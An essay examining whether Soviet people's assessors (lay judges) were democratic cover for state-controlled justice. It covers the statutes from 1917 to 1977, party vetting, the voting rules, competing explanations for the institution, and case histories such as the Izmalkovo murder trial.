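# People's Assessors in Soviet Courts: Lay Judges as Democratic Cover for State-Controlled Justice

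## Who the people's assessors were and what the law allowed them to do

People's assessors were citizens without legal training who served as temporary judges in the trial courts of the Soviet Union and other socialist states. In an ordinary Soviet case, criminal or civil, two assessors sat with one professional judge. In a criminal trial, the three heard the evidence together, then decided in a closed room by majority vote whether the accused was guilty, how the law applied and what the sentence should be. Their votes counted equally, so the two assessors could outvote the judge on any of these questions. Russians nevertheless called them *kivaly*, or "nodders", for agreeing with whatever the judge proposed.

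The Soviet bench of three was a mixed court, in which professional and lay judges decide fact, law and sentence together. In a jury court, lay people decide guilt apart from the professional judge. *Selection of jurors and lay assessors in comparative Perspective*, a study of Eurasian legal systems, treats the mixed court as a hallmark of criminal justice on the European continent, so the Soviet bench was not a communist invention. When jurors acquit against the judge's evident wish, the disagreement is visible because the verdict is theirs alone. Assessors have wider powers on paper, since they also vote on law and sentence, but they use them alongside a professional who knows the statutes and runs the hearing. The court then issues a single judgment, and a reader cannot tell from it who persuaded whom.

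Calling the assessors a facade implies that they appeared to have a power they lacked in practice. People who make this claim often add that the facade gave the courts legitimacy, meaning that those subject to the courts believed the courts had the right to decide. But a powerless bench may convince nobody, and legitimacy does not require a facade, since people may also trust a bench with real power. Assessing either claim has to start with the institution's legal form, which Soviet legislators wrote and rewrote over sixty years.

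### The rules from 1917 to 1977

Within weeks of taking power, the Bolsheviks abolished the jury, along with the tsarist courts, the private bar and the Procuracy, the state prosecuting office. They did this through Decree No. 1 on the courts, dated November 24, 1917 (December 7 in the new calendar). The Soviet state later revived the Procuracy and also had it supervise the legality of what courts and officials did. Terebilov (1978), the Soviet minister of justice, traces the assessors to this decree in *The Soviet Court*, an account for foreign readers. In the new local courts, two lay judges sat with a full-time judge, according to *The Bolshevik experience*, a chapter of *Reforming the Russian Legal System*. Separate revolutionary tribunals dealt with counter-revolution, pillage and sabotage. Each had a chairman and six assessors, whom the provincial or town soviets (elected councils)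 chose.

In early 1918, courts often picked their assessors at random, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. Under a statute of November 30, 1918, general meetings of workers and peasants were to name the candidates, and assessors were to sit in nearly all cases.

The Judiciary Act that the Russian republic passed on October 31, 1922 left much less of the selection to chance. *The Russian Judiciary Act of 1922* (Wagner, 1966) prints the act in an English translation, which calls the assessors "jurors", with a summary of the speech in which Nikolai Krylenko, the acting commissar of justice, presented the bill. Krylenko told the legislators that the bill deliberately broke with democratic elections "from below", which in his view always let in some casual comer, and relied instead on "singling out the staunchest representatives of the proletariat".

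In each county a commission of three (a member of the local executive committee, the local assistant of the provincial prosecutor and a people's judge) divided the assessors' places among factories, villages and army units, roughly 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the total. Factory committees and their rural and military counterparts then chose the candidates, taking into account "the level of their political development". The lists were posted publicly for a week, and any working person could challenge a name. Afterwards the county commission could still strike off anyone it thought below standard. The drafters set the pool at 200 assessors for every court. They counted two assessors and one reserve for each of 52 weeks, which made 156, added a quarter for absentees to reach 195, and rounded up. Each assessor would normally sit for no more than six days a year.

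Terebilov, writing half a century later, reports only that general meetings of workers, peasants and servicemen elected the assessors under this law. According to the text of the act, officials also allocated the places at the start of the process and vetted the names at the end.

Assessors gained constitutional status when article 103 of *The Stalin Constitution* (1936) required them in all courts, except in cases for which a law provided otherwise. Article 109 gave the citizens of each district the right to elect their people's court directly, by secret ballot, for a three-year term. *The Court System* (1938), a statute passed by the Supreme Soviet of the USSR, the national legislature, allowed any citizen with electoral rights to become an assessor and gave assessors "all the rights of judges" while they served. Employed assessors kept their full wages, and nobody had to serve more than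 ten days a year unless a trial ran longer.

Pastukhov (2026), in *Elections and Recall of Judges in People's Court*, dates the first direct elections to the winter of 1948–49, a decade later, and attributes the delay to the war. Terebilov concedes that the elections had a practical flaw, because a district's list had between 100 and 150 candidate assessors and the voters hardly knew them.

The Supreme Soviet moved the election of assessors to the workplace in the Principles of Legislation on the Judicial System, passed on December 25, 1958. The Principles otherwise kept the existing hierarchy of courts, as Szczemielinow (1961) explained to Polish lawyers in *Ustrój sądów Związku Radzieckiego*. *The Participation of People's Assessors in the Administration of Justice in Criminal Cases* (Avrakh 1960), a Moscow dissertation, lists the longer service of two weeks a year among the reform's main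 changes. The legislators also cut the assessors' term from three years to two, with the stated aim of involving more citizens, and lengthened the judge's term to five. This widened the gap in experience between them, because an assessor who served the ordinary maximum now spent only four weeks of a term in court, while the judge sat for five years.

The last Soviet constitution, the Supreme Soviet of the USSR's *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), kept the same arrangement. Article 152 had assessors elected by show of hands for terms of two and a half years, and article 154 repeated that they have all the rights of a judge. Article 155 declared both judges and assessors independent and subject only to the law, whereas the matching article in the 1936 constitution had named only judges.

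| Law | Who chose the assessors for the people's courts | Term | Ordinary limit on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 Judiciary Act | Factory committees, villages and army units, under a county commission | New list every year | 6 days a year |
| 1936 Constitution and 1938 court law | District voters, by secret ballot | 3 years | 10 days a year |
| 1958 Principles | Meetings at workplaces or places of residence | 2 years | 2 weeks a year |
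| 1977 Constitution | The same meetings, by show of hands | 2½ years | Left to ordinary law |

Very large numbers of people served as assessors under these rules. Avrakh gives 543,694 assessors for 52 provinces of the Russian republic in 1926, about two-thirds of them workers and peasants, and 330,000 elected by the republic's voters in 1957. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the republic's borders and the method of selection had both changed in between. Terebilov reports 600,000 for the whole Soviet Union in the 1970s, of whom 40 per cent were industrial workers, nearly 15 per cent farmers and over 40 per cent women. If all of them had served the full two weeks, about 23,000 would have been on the bench in any given week. East Germany had some 50,000 assessors after its 1958 elections, and Czechoslovakia had 53,000 in 1956. These figures are good evidence that many ordinary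 people took part, but not of what they did on the bench.

### From nomination to recall

Under the 1938 law, only Communist Party organisations, trade unions, cooperatives, youth organisations, cultural societies, and general meetings at factories, farms and military units could nominate candidates. Pastukhov points out that the rules the Russian republic issued in 1948 did not allow candidates to nominate themselves. The nominating body had to register its candidate with the executive committee of the local soviet at least 25 days before the vote. Appeals against a refusal went to the higher soviets, whose decision was final.

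After 1958 the process for electing assessors became shorter. Co-workers or neighbours met to discuss the candidates and vote on them. The minimum age was now 25. A draft regulation of 1960 for the Russian republic proposed open voting, and Avrakh defended this by arguing that a thorough discussion of each candidate removed the need for secrecy. That argument is hard to accept, because colleagues who discuss a candidate in front of their manager may have more reason to want a secret ballot. The 1977 constitution still gave voters a secret ballot when they elected judges.

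Courts called elected assessors in rotation. Some split the two weeks of service into periods of four or five days to make it easier for factories to spare their workers, a practice that Avrakh wanted written into the statutes. The law gave assessors the means to inform themselves before reaching a verdict. They could read the case file, the written record of the pre-trial investigation, before the hearing. They joined the preparatory sitting at which the court decided whether the case could go to trial. In the courtroom they could question the accused, the witnesses and the experts, and examine documents and exhibits.

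The law did not require assessors to have any legal knowledge. From 1928 to 1935 the authorities set up study groups for assessors at large factories and village soviets, where members learned about legislation and court practice. In 1960 Avrakh still thought the work needed strengthening, and proposed a standing group of assessors in every workplace, along with an oath.

The 1938 law required only the people's judge to report to the electors, but by 1977 the Supreme Soviet of the USSR had written the same duty for assessors into the constitution. In practice, much of this reporting consisted of the court informing the public. Terebilov describes assessors who gave their electors talks on legal subjects and helped judges check that people had carried out the court's decisions. Such talks taught factory workers what the courts expected of them, which fits the official view of the assessor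 as an educator of fellow workers.

Under the 1938 law, only a recall by the electors or a criminal sentence could remove an assessor from office. More than twenty years later, Avrakh complained that no statute yet set out the grounds or procedure for recall. Avrakh suggested that the meeting that had elected an assessor should be able to recall them for a crime, neglect of duty or damage to the court's authority, once the local executive committee had agreed to put the question to a vote. Pastukhov has traced how executive committees meanwhile went on dismissing judges, in breach of the 1938 law. The republics regulated the recall of judges in 1961 and 1962, but the executive committee still checked each request and called the vote, so electors could not recall a judge without it.

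The Communist Party's role in this process was partly written into law. Party organisations came first in the statutory list of bodies that could nominate assessors. Article 126 of *The Stalin Constitution* also described the party as the "leading core" of all organisations of working people, which included the trade unions and societies that could nominate. Local party officials also screened the assessors informally, according to *The Bolshevik experience*. The published qualifications could change without a new statute. The Soviet minister of justice widened the requirements in the 1948 and 1951 election rules by order, according to Sevryukov (2014) in *The Organisational and Legal Mechanism for Empowering People's Judges in the RSFSR*.

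The fullest account of party vetting concerns judges. Pastukhov reports that two historians, T. N. Ilina and N. A. Bogdanova, found in the archives of the Kursk region that personnel officials and the ministry of justice picked the candidates about six months before an election. Law-enforcement agencies then checked them, and party bodies gave the final approval. The historians considered the nominating meetings a formality. Pastukhov accepts that the party's influence was strong, but he regards the vetting as a form of popular control because Soviet doctrine merged state and society. He also takes the result of the first elections, with a turnout of about 99.87 per cent and some 0.7 per cent of votes against all candidates, as a possible sign of trust. That inference is weak, because when officials have approved the candidates in advance and campaigned to bring out the voters, near-total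 turnout reflects their organisation at least as much as confidence in the courts.

The party probably vetted assessors less closely than judges. Avrakh's figures show that members and candidate members of the party and its youth league made up 8 per cent of the 9,229 assessors in the rural districts of the Tatar republic in 1925. Wagner reports that communists made up 95.5 per cent of lower-court judges by 1935. The two figures come from different places and are ten years apart, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the party controlled the judge's seat far more firmly than the two assessors' seats.

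### Two votes against one

In the deliberation room, each member of the court gave an opinion on whether the prosecution had proved the crime and whether the defendant was guilty. The judge spoke and voted last. A simple majority decided every question. A member who lost the vote still had to sign the judgment but could write a separate opinion, which the court put in the case record but did not make public. According to Terebilov, a higher court then examined the case, either on appeal or as part of its supervision of lower courts.

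On a yes-or-no question such as guilt, any two of the three members of the court, the judge and two assessors, could outvote the third. The assessors could therefore overrule the judge if they voted together.

Because both assessors had to disagree with the judge to outvote him, this could be rare even if they thought independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor independently disagrees with the judge in one case out of ten. At least one assessor will then disagree in 19 cases out of 100, but both will disagree in only one. Counting the cases in which the judge was outvoted would therefore miss most of the disagreement. It would also miss every case in which the judge gave way during the discussion, or softened a proposal because the assessors were likely to resist it. Separate opinions and reports of changed minds are better measures, though both are harder to find.

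The best-known early statement about the assessors' passivity comes from Wagner, who relied on the American scholar John Hazard. Wagner wrote that there seemed to be only one reported case in which assessors had outvoted a judge, and concluded that they hardly ever dared to contradict the judge. *The Bolshevik experience* is more cautious. It notes that courts voted behind closed doors, so outsiders do not know what effect the assessors had, and it treats the belief that the judge's prestige and legal education settled matters as an assumption. That caution is justified. Wagner may well have been right about the assessors, but one reported case is weak evidence, because separate opinions stayed in the file and most Soviet courts did not publish their decisions. A foreign scholar in 1966 would have heard of very few such defeats even if they had been common.

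The statutes themselves set some limits on the assessors' power. Appeals went to panels of three professional judges, with no assessors. The 1938 law also let the highest procurators and the presidents of the supreme courts protest against judgments that had already taken effect. Professional judges could therefore set aside an acquittal that two assessors had reached over the trial judge's objection.

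Assessors did not take part in every case. Krylenko's 1922 report left military and transport tribunals without them. Under Stalin, special boards of the interior ministry could send people to camps without following any court procedure. By the 1970s, judges in the ordinary courts could sit without assessors only in minor cases, such as petty hooliganism and small thefts.

Soviet jurists discussed other designs. In 1957 R. D. Rakhunov proposed in the newspaper *Izvestia* dividing the court into two panels. Several others wanted four or even six assessors for especially dangerous crimes, which would have required the judge to win over two or three of them instead of one. Avrakh opposed both ideas, arguing that two panels would reduce the assessors' rights and end their equality with the judge, and that a bench of three already reached lawful and well-founded verdicts in the great majority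 of cases. In the second argument, Avrakh assumed that the existing verdicts were sound and so left open whether more assessors would have changed them.

### The nickname and the states that keep the institution

The assessors' nickname, *kivaly* ("nodders"), comes from the Russian verb for nodding, and it outlived the Soviet courts. In the mid-2000s, several post-Soviet states were considering a return to lay participation, and Kazakhstan had passed a law for courts of judges and lay assessors. Advice to reformers at that time included a warning that bringing back the "nodders" would further undermine public trust in the judiciary. The nickname reflects the assessors' reputation but doesn't show how often they gave way to the judge. It also casts some doubt on the idea that they made the courts look democratic, because people joked about them.

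Russia has since given up the mixed court, but China, Vietnam, Cuba and Belarus have kept lay assessors alongside professional judges. In China, two assessors may sit with one judge, or four assessors with three judges. Officials draw most assessors at random from residents over 28, and no more than a fifth of assessor positions may go to people who applied or whom local communities recommended.

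### Three claims to test

The charge that people's assessors were democratic cover for state-controlled justice combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that assessors had little influence. Because the three people deciding a case deliberated in a closed room, only records of disagreement or testimony from those who sat there can settle this. The second is that party officials, the Procuracy and the higher courts controlled the outcome, which requires proof that they decided cases or told judges how to decide them. The third is that the assessors' presence made the courts more acceptable to defendants and the public. Statutes and court files cannot establish what those people believed.

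None of the three follows from another. Assessors may defer to a judge who has received no instructions. A judge may take orders in a handful of political cases but argue freely with the assessors about a burglary. Citizens may see through the arrangement, as those who coined the nickname evidently did.

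## Theories of why a one-party state seated lay judges

A dictatorship can run its courts without lay judges. Franco removed them from Spanish courts altogether in 1939. Thaman (2007), in *The Nullification of the Russian Jury*, observes that the most repressive governments have always relied on career judges, and that a dictatorship struggles to tolerate lay participation unless it reduces the lay members to yes-sayers. The Soviet government nevertheless had hundreds of thousands of citizens serve as lay judges, and it kept the practice for seventy years.

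Officials and scholars have given five explanations for why the Soviet state seated lay judges. Assessors were supposed to learn to govern by judging, to watch judges whom the new rulers distrusted, to take the law back to their workplaces, to provide cheap labour, or to make a state-controlled court look democratic. Each motive would have left different evidence in the laws, the court records and the behaviour of officials.

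### Learning to govern by judging

In March 1919 the Communist Party's Eighth Congress adopted a programme that called for gradually drawing the whole working population into government, including the administration of justice. Avrakh traces the Soviet theory of the assessor to this programme. In an earlier draft that Terebilov quotes, Lenin described the new courts as based on the participation of the working and exploited classes, "and only of these classes", in administering the state.

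One explanation for seating lay judges comes from the Marxist view that the state is a means by which one class rules over others and will disappear once classes do. Until then, workers needed practice in running public affairs without a caste of officials. Trial courts were a good place to get it because the disputes were familiar and the service was short.

The Bolshevik theorist Preobrazhensky (1921) wrote in *Proletarian Courts* that the working class did not intend to rule forever and so had no need of "dozens of volumes of laws". It would express its will in a few basic decrees and let elected judges interpret them, and every worker would have the right to serve as a judge. As the state died out, the court would become an organ of public opinion whose decisions carried only moral weight. At the party's Twenty-First Congress, Nikita Khrushchev likewise described the growth of citizens'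 own initiative as the route from the socialist state to communist self-government. Avrakh's dissertation opens with that speech.

If Soviet leaders meant this seriously, they should have rotated large numbers of people through the courts, taught them, given them more responsibility as they learned, and eventually reduced the professional judge's role. The large pools of assessors, the short service and the study groups of the 1930s all fit this pattern. The later history fits less well, since the professional judge's role never shrank, and in 1958 the legislators lengthened the judge's term while shortening the assessors'.

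A lack of dissent, however, would not count against this explanation, because the doctrine never promised assessors who were independent of the ruling party. In theory, the judge and the assessors served the same class and wanted the same result, so a Soviet jurist could consider a court without disagreement a success. Better evidence would be whether assessors questioned witnesses, whether they understood cases better by the end of their terms, and how many became judges.

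### Watching judges whom the new rulers distrusted

The Bolsheviks abolished the tsarist courts but still needed people who knew how a court worked. Decree No. 1 required court employees to stay at their posts under officials appointed by the local soviets, and Terebilov complains of "sabotage and abuses" by officials of the old judiciary. The new government therefore had good reason to seat two workers next to whoever knew the law. Xin He's *Double Whammy* (2016), an interview study of Chinese assessors, describes the assessors of the Soviet bloc as a control on professional judges from a bourgeois class.

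On this account, assessors should have mattered most in the early years and in the gravest cases, and less as the state trained its own judges. The number of assessors changed in roughly this way. *Forms of Lay Participation in Justice in Russia and China* (Gavrilova and Danshin, 2025) reports that Decree No. 2, in early 1918, put twelve assessors alongside one judge in criminal cases. The statute of November 1918 required six for extremely serious crimes and two for everything else. By 1922 the number was two in every trial court.

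Other facts fit poorly with the theory that assessors were there to keep political watch over judges from the tsarist courts. Under Decree No. 1 the soviets elected the first judges, so a tsarist judge could return to the bench only with a soviet's approval. Party members were also apparently much rarer among the assessors than among the judges, which made the assessors an odd choice as political guardians.

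East Germany fits this explanation even less well. According to BMG (1959), a critical account of East German justice published by a West German ministry, the first courses for new "people's judges" lasted six months in 1945 and eight in 1946, and later courses lasted one or two years. By 1959 most judges and prosecutors had trained after the war without attending a university law faculty. Yet East German legislators did not remove the remaining inequality between assessors and judges until October 1952, after the courses had been producing politically acceptable judges for seven years. If distrust of the old judges had been the main motive, we would expect this change in 1945.

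A broader version of this explanation survives these objections. Rulers may distrust even judges who are loyal party members, because they could take bribes or favour friends. Avrakh defends collective decisions partly on the ground that each judge's opinion has to stand up to the others' views. Gavrilova and Danshin quote Ma Xiwu, who headed a branch of the supreme court in a communist-held region of wartime China, as saying that assessors would place court proceedings "under the supervision of the people". If assessors did act as supervisors, the files of justice ministries and party committees should contain their complaints about judges.

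### Taking the law back to the workplace

Courts could also influence factories through the assessors. Avrakh wrote that assessors carry the ideas of Soviet legality "from the courts to the masses". Gavrilova and Danshin list three main functions for assessors, which are judging, popular control, and a third that combines legal education, the re-education of offenders and crime prevention. A lathe operator who had spent two weeks in court could explain to colleagues why the judge had sent a thief to prison, and they might believe a fellow worker more readily than a visiting lawyer.

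East German officials took this side of the work further. In 1956 Hilde Benjamin, the minister of justice, wanted assessors to join the activist groups attached to local commissions on police and justice and to popularise socialist law there. A year earlier Graß, another East German writer, had claimed more aggressively that the assessors' help would make the courts a sharper instrument against spies, saboteurs and West Germany's military treaties. Both passages come from BMG, which had an interest in choosing damaging ones, but it took them from *Neue Justiz*, an East German law journal. Avrakh admired the groups East German assessors had formed in their workplaces and recommended them as a model for Soviet enterprises.

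Assessors were only one of the links between East German courts and workplaces. *Participation of Representatives of Collective in the Criminal Procedure* (Buchholz, 1987) describes another, a representative of the defendant's work team or neighbourhood who told the court what the group thought of the offence, its motives and the right remedy, but had no vote. Such representatives took part in about 75 per cent of proceedings. East Germany also let the collectives themselves judge many minor cases, and they were to do so "close to the people", according to *The Problem Can Be Solved Only by Those Imbued with a Socialist Sense of Justice*, a study of the country's lower courts. Because East Germany had these other ways to reach workplaces, it had less need of assessors for education alone.

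If education was the purpose, we would expect officials to have counted the assessors' talks and visits more carefully than their votes, spread the seats across many workplaces, and chosen people whom colleagues respected. We would also expect them to have worried more about assessors who stayed silent in the factory than about those who stayed silent in court.

This role could also have weakened the assessors as judges. Avrakh proposed that when a higher court found a verdict unlawful, it should send its ruling to the assessors' workplaces for discussion. Colleagues would then have publicly debated what the higher court's professional judges had deemed an assessor's mistake. An assessor facing that prospect would have been safest agreeing with the trial judge.

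### Free labour for crowded courts

Soviet courts of the 1920s needed help. Under the tsars, peasant courts, forest guards and excise officials had handled many petty offences. The Bolsheviks abolished the peasant courts and the excise agency and ended forest guards' power to punish, and the cases moved to the people's courts. Solomon (1981–82), in *Criminalization and Decriminalization in Soviet Criminal Policy, 1917-1941*, found that in 1923 judges completed only half of their cases each quarter. Home brewing and illegal timber cutting alone produced over half of the Russian republic's convictions in 1924.

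The government responded by moving cases out of court. From 1925, after an investigation led by Aron Solts, an old Bolshevik, police and local officials took over cases of home brewing for personal use, small timber thefts and first offences of hooliganism. The average people's judge handled 795 cases in 1924 and 523 in 1925. The courts had filled up again by 1927, so the leadership sent petty cases to comrades' courts in factories and to village social courts, where lay people decided them without a professional judge.

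The leadership used unpaid citizens to relieve the courts, but mainly in bodies that replaced the ordinary bench. Adding two assessors to a judge does not make a trial quicker, and the 1922 law saved time by letting judges hear less important cases without them.

The assessors look cheap only in comparison with a bench of three professional judges. Replacing the 23,000 or so who could have been sitting in any week of the 1970s would have meant training and paying a similar number of extra judges, whereas the assessors' employers went on paying their wages. The saving is a good reason to choose lay people once a government has decided that three people should hear a case, but it does not explain why the government wanted three.

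Assessors could also make up for a shortage of judges. The 1938 court law allowed an assessor to stand in for the people's judge in certain circumstances. Xin He, citing a later book by Solomon, adds that the Soviet government occasionally, and only briefly, gave lay judges important roles to reduce backlogs. If the need for labour was the main motive, assessors' responsibilities should have risen and fallen with the number of cases and vacant judgeships.

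### Making a controlled court look democratic

Combining two of Thaman's claims gives the facade theory of the assessors, in which the state gained credit for popular participation while officials kept control of the result. The first claim is that the assessors depended completely on the judge, who depended on local officials and the Procuracy. The second is that lay participation in general helps to legitimise criminal punishment and build confidence in the courts. Thaman's phrase "democratic window-dressing" described Russia's jury reforms after 1991, not the assessors.

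Soviet writers applied this theory to their opponents. Preobrazhensky argued that capitalist states allow workers to sit on juries once those workers accept the laws of capital as their own, so that judgments in the interest of capital can pass as "verdicts of the people themselves". Avrakh accused Western scholars of creating an appearance of democracy around courts that served the ruling class. Soviet leaders plainly understood that a lay bench could have this effect, although these arguments do not prove that they planned to use their own courts in the same way.

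A democratic appearance is a more plausible motive for seating lay judges after 1936 than in 1917. The early Bolsheviks did not try very hard to look democratic in the Western sense. Preobrazhensky wrote that the new court "makes no effort to conceal" its class character, and he dismissed as reactionary the old socialist demand that the whole people should elect the judges. Fifteen years later Stalin's constitution granted that demand.

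If the assessors had no power, the simplest explanation for how they could make a court more acceptable is that people were deceived into believing they helped to decide cases. This explanation fits the usual definition of legitimacy as a belief, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Beetham rejects that definition in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argues that if legitimacy were only a belief, governments could produce it through good public relations, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of bad publicity rather than anything wrong with the system itself.

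Beetham calls power legitimate when people acquire and exercise it under justifiable rules and with evidence of consent. That evidence must be "consent expressed through actions", according to a passage quoted in Beyond the Horizon's *Book Review The Legitimation of Power* (2022). GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* pairs each of Beetham's criteria with a way of failing it. Rulers who break the rules hold power illegitimately, rules that do not match people's shared beliefs leave a "legitimacy deficit", and the third criterion fails when subordinates withdraw their consent.

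Lay participation could support the court even if nobody was deceived about the assessors' influence. A weaver might accept a nomination, sit beside a judge for two weeks and sign the judgments. Her colleagues would see her taking part in the state's justice but not how she voted. Even if she changed nothing, her service would count as evidence of consent, and she might find it harder to attack the court after signing its verdicts.

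Beetham's account also suggests two ways this could fail. First, service shows consent only if people can refuse it, and a worker nominated by the factory meeting may not have felt free to refuse. Second, the rule that workers should judge rests on the belief that they actually do. People who called the assessors "nodders" had noticed that practice did not match the rule, which is what Beetham means by a deficit.

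*Rule by Law* (Ginsburg and Moustafa, 2008), a collection on courts under authoritarian governments, disputes the assumption that such courts are merely pawns and shows that rulers use them for many tasks of government. These tasks include attracting investment, disciplining officials, holding elite coalitions together and legitimising controversial reforms, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary of a 2007 article by Moustafa. Discipline and legitimacy mattered in the Soviet Union, though its planned economy had little need for investors.

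A one-party state has two reasons to leave its courts some independence. A central government that wants to catch corrupt local bosses can't rely on judges who obey them, and defendants have little reason to respect a court whose verdicts are always predictable. A careful ruler might therefore leave burglaries and divorces largely to the courts and interfere only when something important is at stake.

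If officials kept the assessors mainly for appearance, they would probably have publicised the elections and the workers on the bench, kept the deliberations secret, and shown little interest in whether the assessors contributed anything. The secrecy of the separate opinion fits this theory, but it is weak evidence because courts in many countries keep their deliberations secret.

### Who was supposed to be persuaded

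Any democratic appearance the assessors gave the courts had at least four audiences. Each saw a different part of the institution, so evidence that it impressed one is weak evidence that it impressed the others.

| Audience | What its members could see | What would show that it persuaded them |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | Elections, open trials, talks at work | More trust in courts with assessors than in courts without them |
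| Defendants | Two lay people beside the judge | Greater acceptance of the verdict when assessors took part |
| Assessors | The deliberation itself | A better opinion of the courts after service than before |
| Foreigners | Constitutions, translated books, guided visits | Favourable accounts by foreign lawyers and visitors |

The Soviet government clearly cared what foreigners thought. Its bureau in New York published Preobrazhensky's article in a magazine there, and a Moscow press issued Terebilov's book in English. Not every foreign reader was impressed, and BMG quoted East German articles about assessors as evidence of political justice.

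If the state wanted only a facade, it is hard to explain why it rotated so many assessors through the courts. Apart from the judge, only the assessors saw what happened in the deliberation room. If the judge simply told them what to sign, each election sent more witnesses of this back to their factories. A small group of reliable party members, rotated less often, could have kept up the same appearance.

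Beetham's emphasis on action, however, suggests that people who have signed a verdict may defend it to defend themselves, so a large number of assessors would also mean many people with a stake in the courts. Interviews with former assessors could help show whether they had become disappointed witnesses or loyal participants.

### Mixed motives and unplanned facades

The five explanations are compatible. A government that distrusted its judges in 1918 could value the assessors' free labour in the 1920s and their educational talks under Khrushchev, while keeping the same bench of three. Officials in the same ministry may also have wanted different things from the assessors. In East Germany and China, communist leaders adopted an established Soviet model, and imitation may explain much of what they did.

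The Soviet institution grew partly out of local practice. Izvestiia's *In a People's Court* (1917) reported on a court of workers and soldiers in the Vyborg district of Petrograd. The judges invited two members of the audience to speak for conviction and two against. After one workman spoke up for a soldier accused of firing his rifle while drunk, the court freed the soldier and dismissed him from the militia. A Bolshevik newspaper had good reason to choose a flattering scene. But Avrakh records that Vyborg and several other places set up courts with strong lay participation before Decree No. 1, under the guidance of party organisations, and that the decree closely matched them. Gavrilova and Danshin trace the arrangement of one permanent judge and two elected assessors to 1775, when Catherine the Great introduced it in the district courts of the nobility.

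An institution with such origins could become a facade without anyone designing it as one. Legislators might sincerely want workers to judge and give them an equal vote, but limit their service to two weeks because they worried about lost production. A judge with hundreds of cases would then have little time to explain the file to the assessors, and would know that a higher court could overturn a badly reasoned judgment. Two tired assessors who had never read the criminal code would tend to agree with a judge who knew it. Each step makes sense on its own, but together they could produce a court in which the lay majority almost never outvoted the judge.

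Proving that the state intended the assessors as cover would require internal documents, such as an instruction to keep them for show while telling judges to ignore them. Officials' reactions to passive assessors are also evidence, because officials who wanted them only for show would have had no reason to change anything. Avrakh's dissertation treats passivity as a fault to correct. Its section on making assessors more independent and active at trial recommends matching them to suitable cases, letting them study the file in good time and training judges to draw them into the questioning. This suggests that at least some Soviet jurists believed in the institution, although a doctoral candidate working on the courts of Kazan may not have known what the party leadership wanted from it.

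## Archives and case histories on where decisions were made

Many officials handled a Soviet criminal case before two assessors voted on it, and often more did afterwards. *Brezhnev's War on Crime* (Dowling, 2017) reconstructs a case that began in June 1965 with the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl in Izmalkovo, a village near Moscow. Officials had several chances to settle that case without the assessors, as they did in most other criminal cases.

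### From confession to acquittal in Izmalkovo

The police closed the case in December 1965 without finding a culprit. The girl's mother wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee and to the well-known writers who lived nearby, and the committee reportedly placed the case under its own supervision. A new investigator then arrested two of the girl's classmates, Sasha Kabanov and Alik Burov, after an elderly neighbour remembered hearing the girl shout at them. Both boys confessed after the authorities cut them off from their families and, in breach of Soviet law, put them in cells with grown men. One of these men told Kabanov that judges liked a confession and that a denial would make things worse.

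The boys withdrew their confessions after their parents hired lawyers. In early 1967 the Moscow regional court sent the case back to the Procuracy for more investigation without convicting or acquitting them. All the judges of that court then refused to try it again, saying that the girl's mother had no confidence in them. Dowling suspects that they wanted to avoid a case the party was watching. In September the Moscow City Court, under a judge named Kareva, convicted both boys and gave them the maximum sentence. The Supreme Court of the Russian republic acquitted them in 1969.

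By law two assessors sat with Kareva, and at least one of them must have voted to convict. Neither appears in Dowling's account, which draws on the memoirs of the defence lawyer Dina Kaminskaya and the reports of the journalist Olga Chaikovskaya. Kaminskaya remembered a different lay participant, the literary critic Sara Babenysheva. The Moscow writers' organisation had sent Babenysheva as a "people's prosecutor", who spoke for a public body but had no vote. She came to support the charges but ended up arguing for the defence. The neighbour had first drawn suspicion by blaming herself for the death while leading the mourning at the girl's memorial, and Babenysheva pointed out that such self-reproach was a customary part of the lament.

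The assessors' absence from these memories is modest evidence that they were passive. Kaminskaya could not enter the deliberation room, where an assessor who said nothing in public may have argued. But she was looking hard for allies in that courtroom and would probably have noticed a sympathetic assessor. The only allies she named were Chaikovskaya, Babenysheva and her fellow defence lawyer.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the acquittal. The Supreme Court questioned the witnesses again, as a trial court does. Trial courts normally included assessors, so lay judges may have voted to free the boys. Kaminskaya and Chaikovskaya both credited the presiding judge, Ivan Petukhov. Dowling adds that if political supervision helped convict the boys, it may just as well have helped acquit them.

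Lay people didn't necessarily side with the accused. Most of the village believed the boys were guilty, and neighbours shouted "Murderer!" when the investigator took them back to the scene. Two assessors from a similar village might have convicted them without prompting from the judge.

### What the court had before it

The investigator controlled most of what the assessors would learn about a case. In Izmalkovo, the investigator filmed the boys retracing their steps, but the film broke off at a crucial part of the route. Loud music drowned out part of the taped interrogation, and the defence lawyers later proved that the investigators had used the gap to add passages to the written transcript. Assessors who read the case file before such a hearing would have seen the doctored transcript.

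The American lawyer George Fletcher watched a more ordinary trial in Kiev and described it in The New York Review of Books in 1989. Two employees of a clothing shop, Patov and Levitchuk, had taken 20,000 rubles from its funds, mostly to buy raincoat cloth outside the official plan. The judge sat between two assessors, women in their fifties, and questioned Patov with the results of the investigation in front of him. Patov had spent a year in custody, while Levitchuk had got out after four months by cooperating with the investigator.

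Defence lawyers could add little to the file. They first met their clients when the investigation was over, and they told Fletcher that they did not interview witnesses. Senior Procuracy officials considered such interviews a breach of professional ethics. The lawyers said their best chance of getting charges reduced or dropped came just before the trial, when they could try to persuade the investigator. The assessors had not yet taken their seats at that point.

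Fletcher asked Levitchuk whether his lawyer would argue for an acquittal. Levitchuk laughed and said there was nothing like that there. The court sentenced him to five years and Patov to seven, well below the maximum of fifteen, and cleared Levitchuk of one minor charge. Fletcher wrote that the assessors would unofficially defer to the judge, but this was his understanding of the system, as he had seen them only in the courtroom and not in deliberation.

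Before a trial could begin, the judge had to rule that the evidence in the file was sufficient. Thaman argues that the judge effectively prejudged the case in doing so, then tried the same facts with something close to a presumption of guilt. To acquit, the judge would have had to admit that the earlier ruling was mistaken or that the hearing had completely changed the case. Assessors joined the preparatory sittings, but they were new to a file the judge had already studied.

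If the evidence proved too weak during the trial, the judge, according to Thaman, would return the case to the investigators instead of acquitting, on the understanding that they would find "new" evidence. When they found none, the case disappeared without a judgment clearing the accused. The regional court returned the Izmalkovo case in this way, although the investigators there continued to pursue it.

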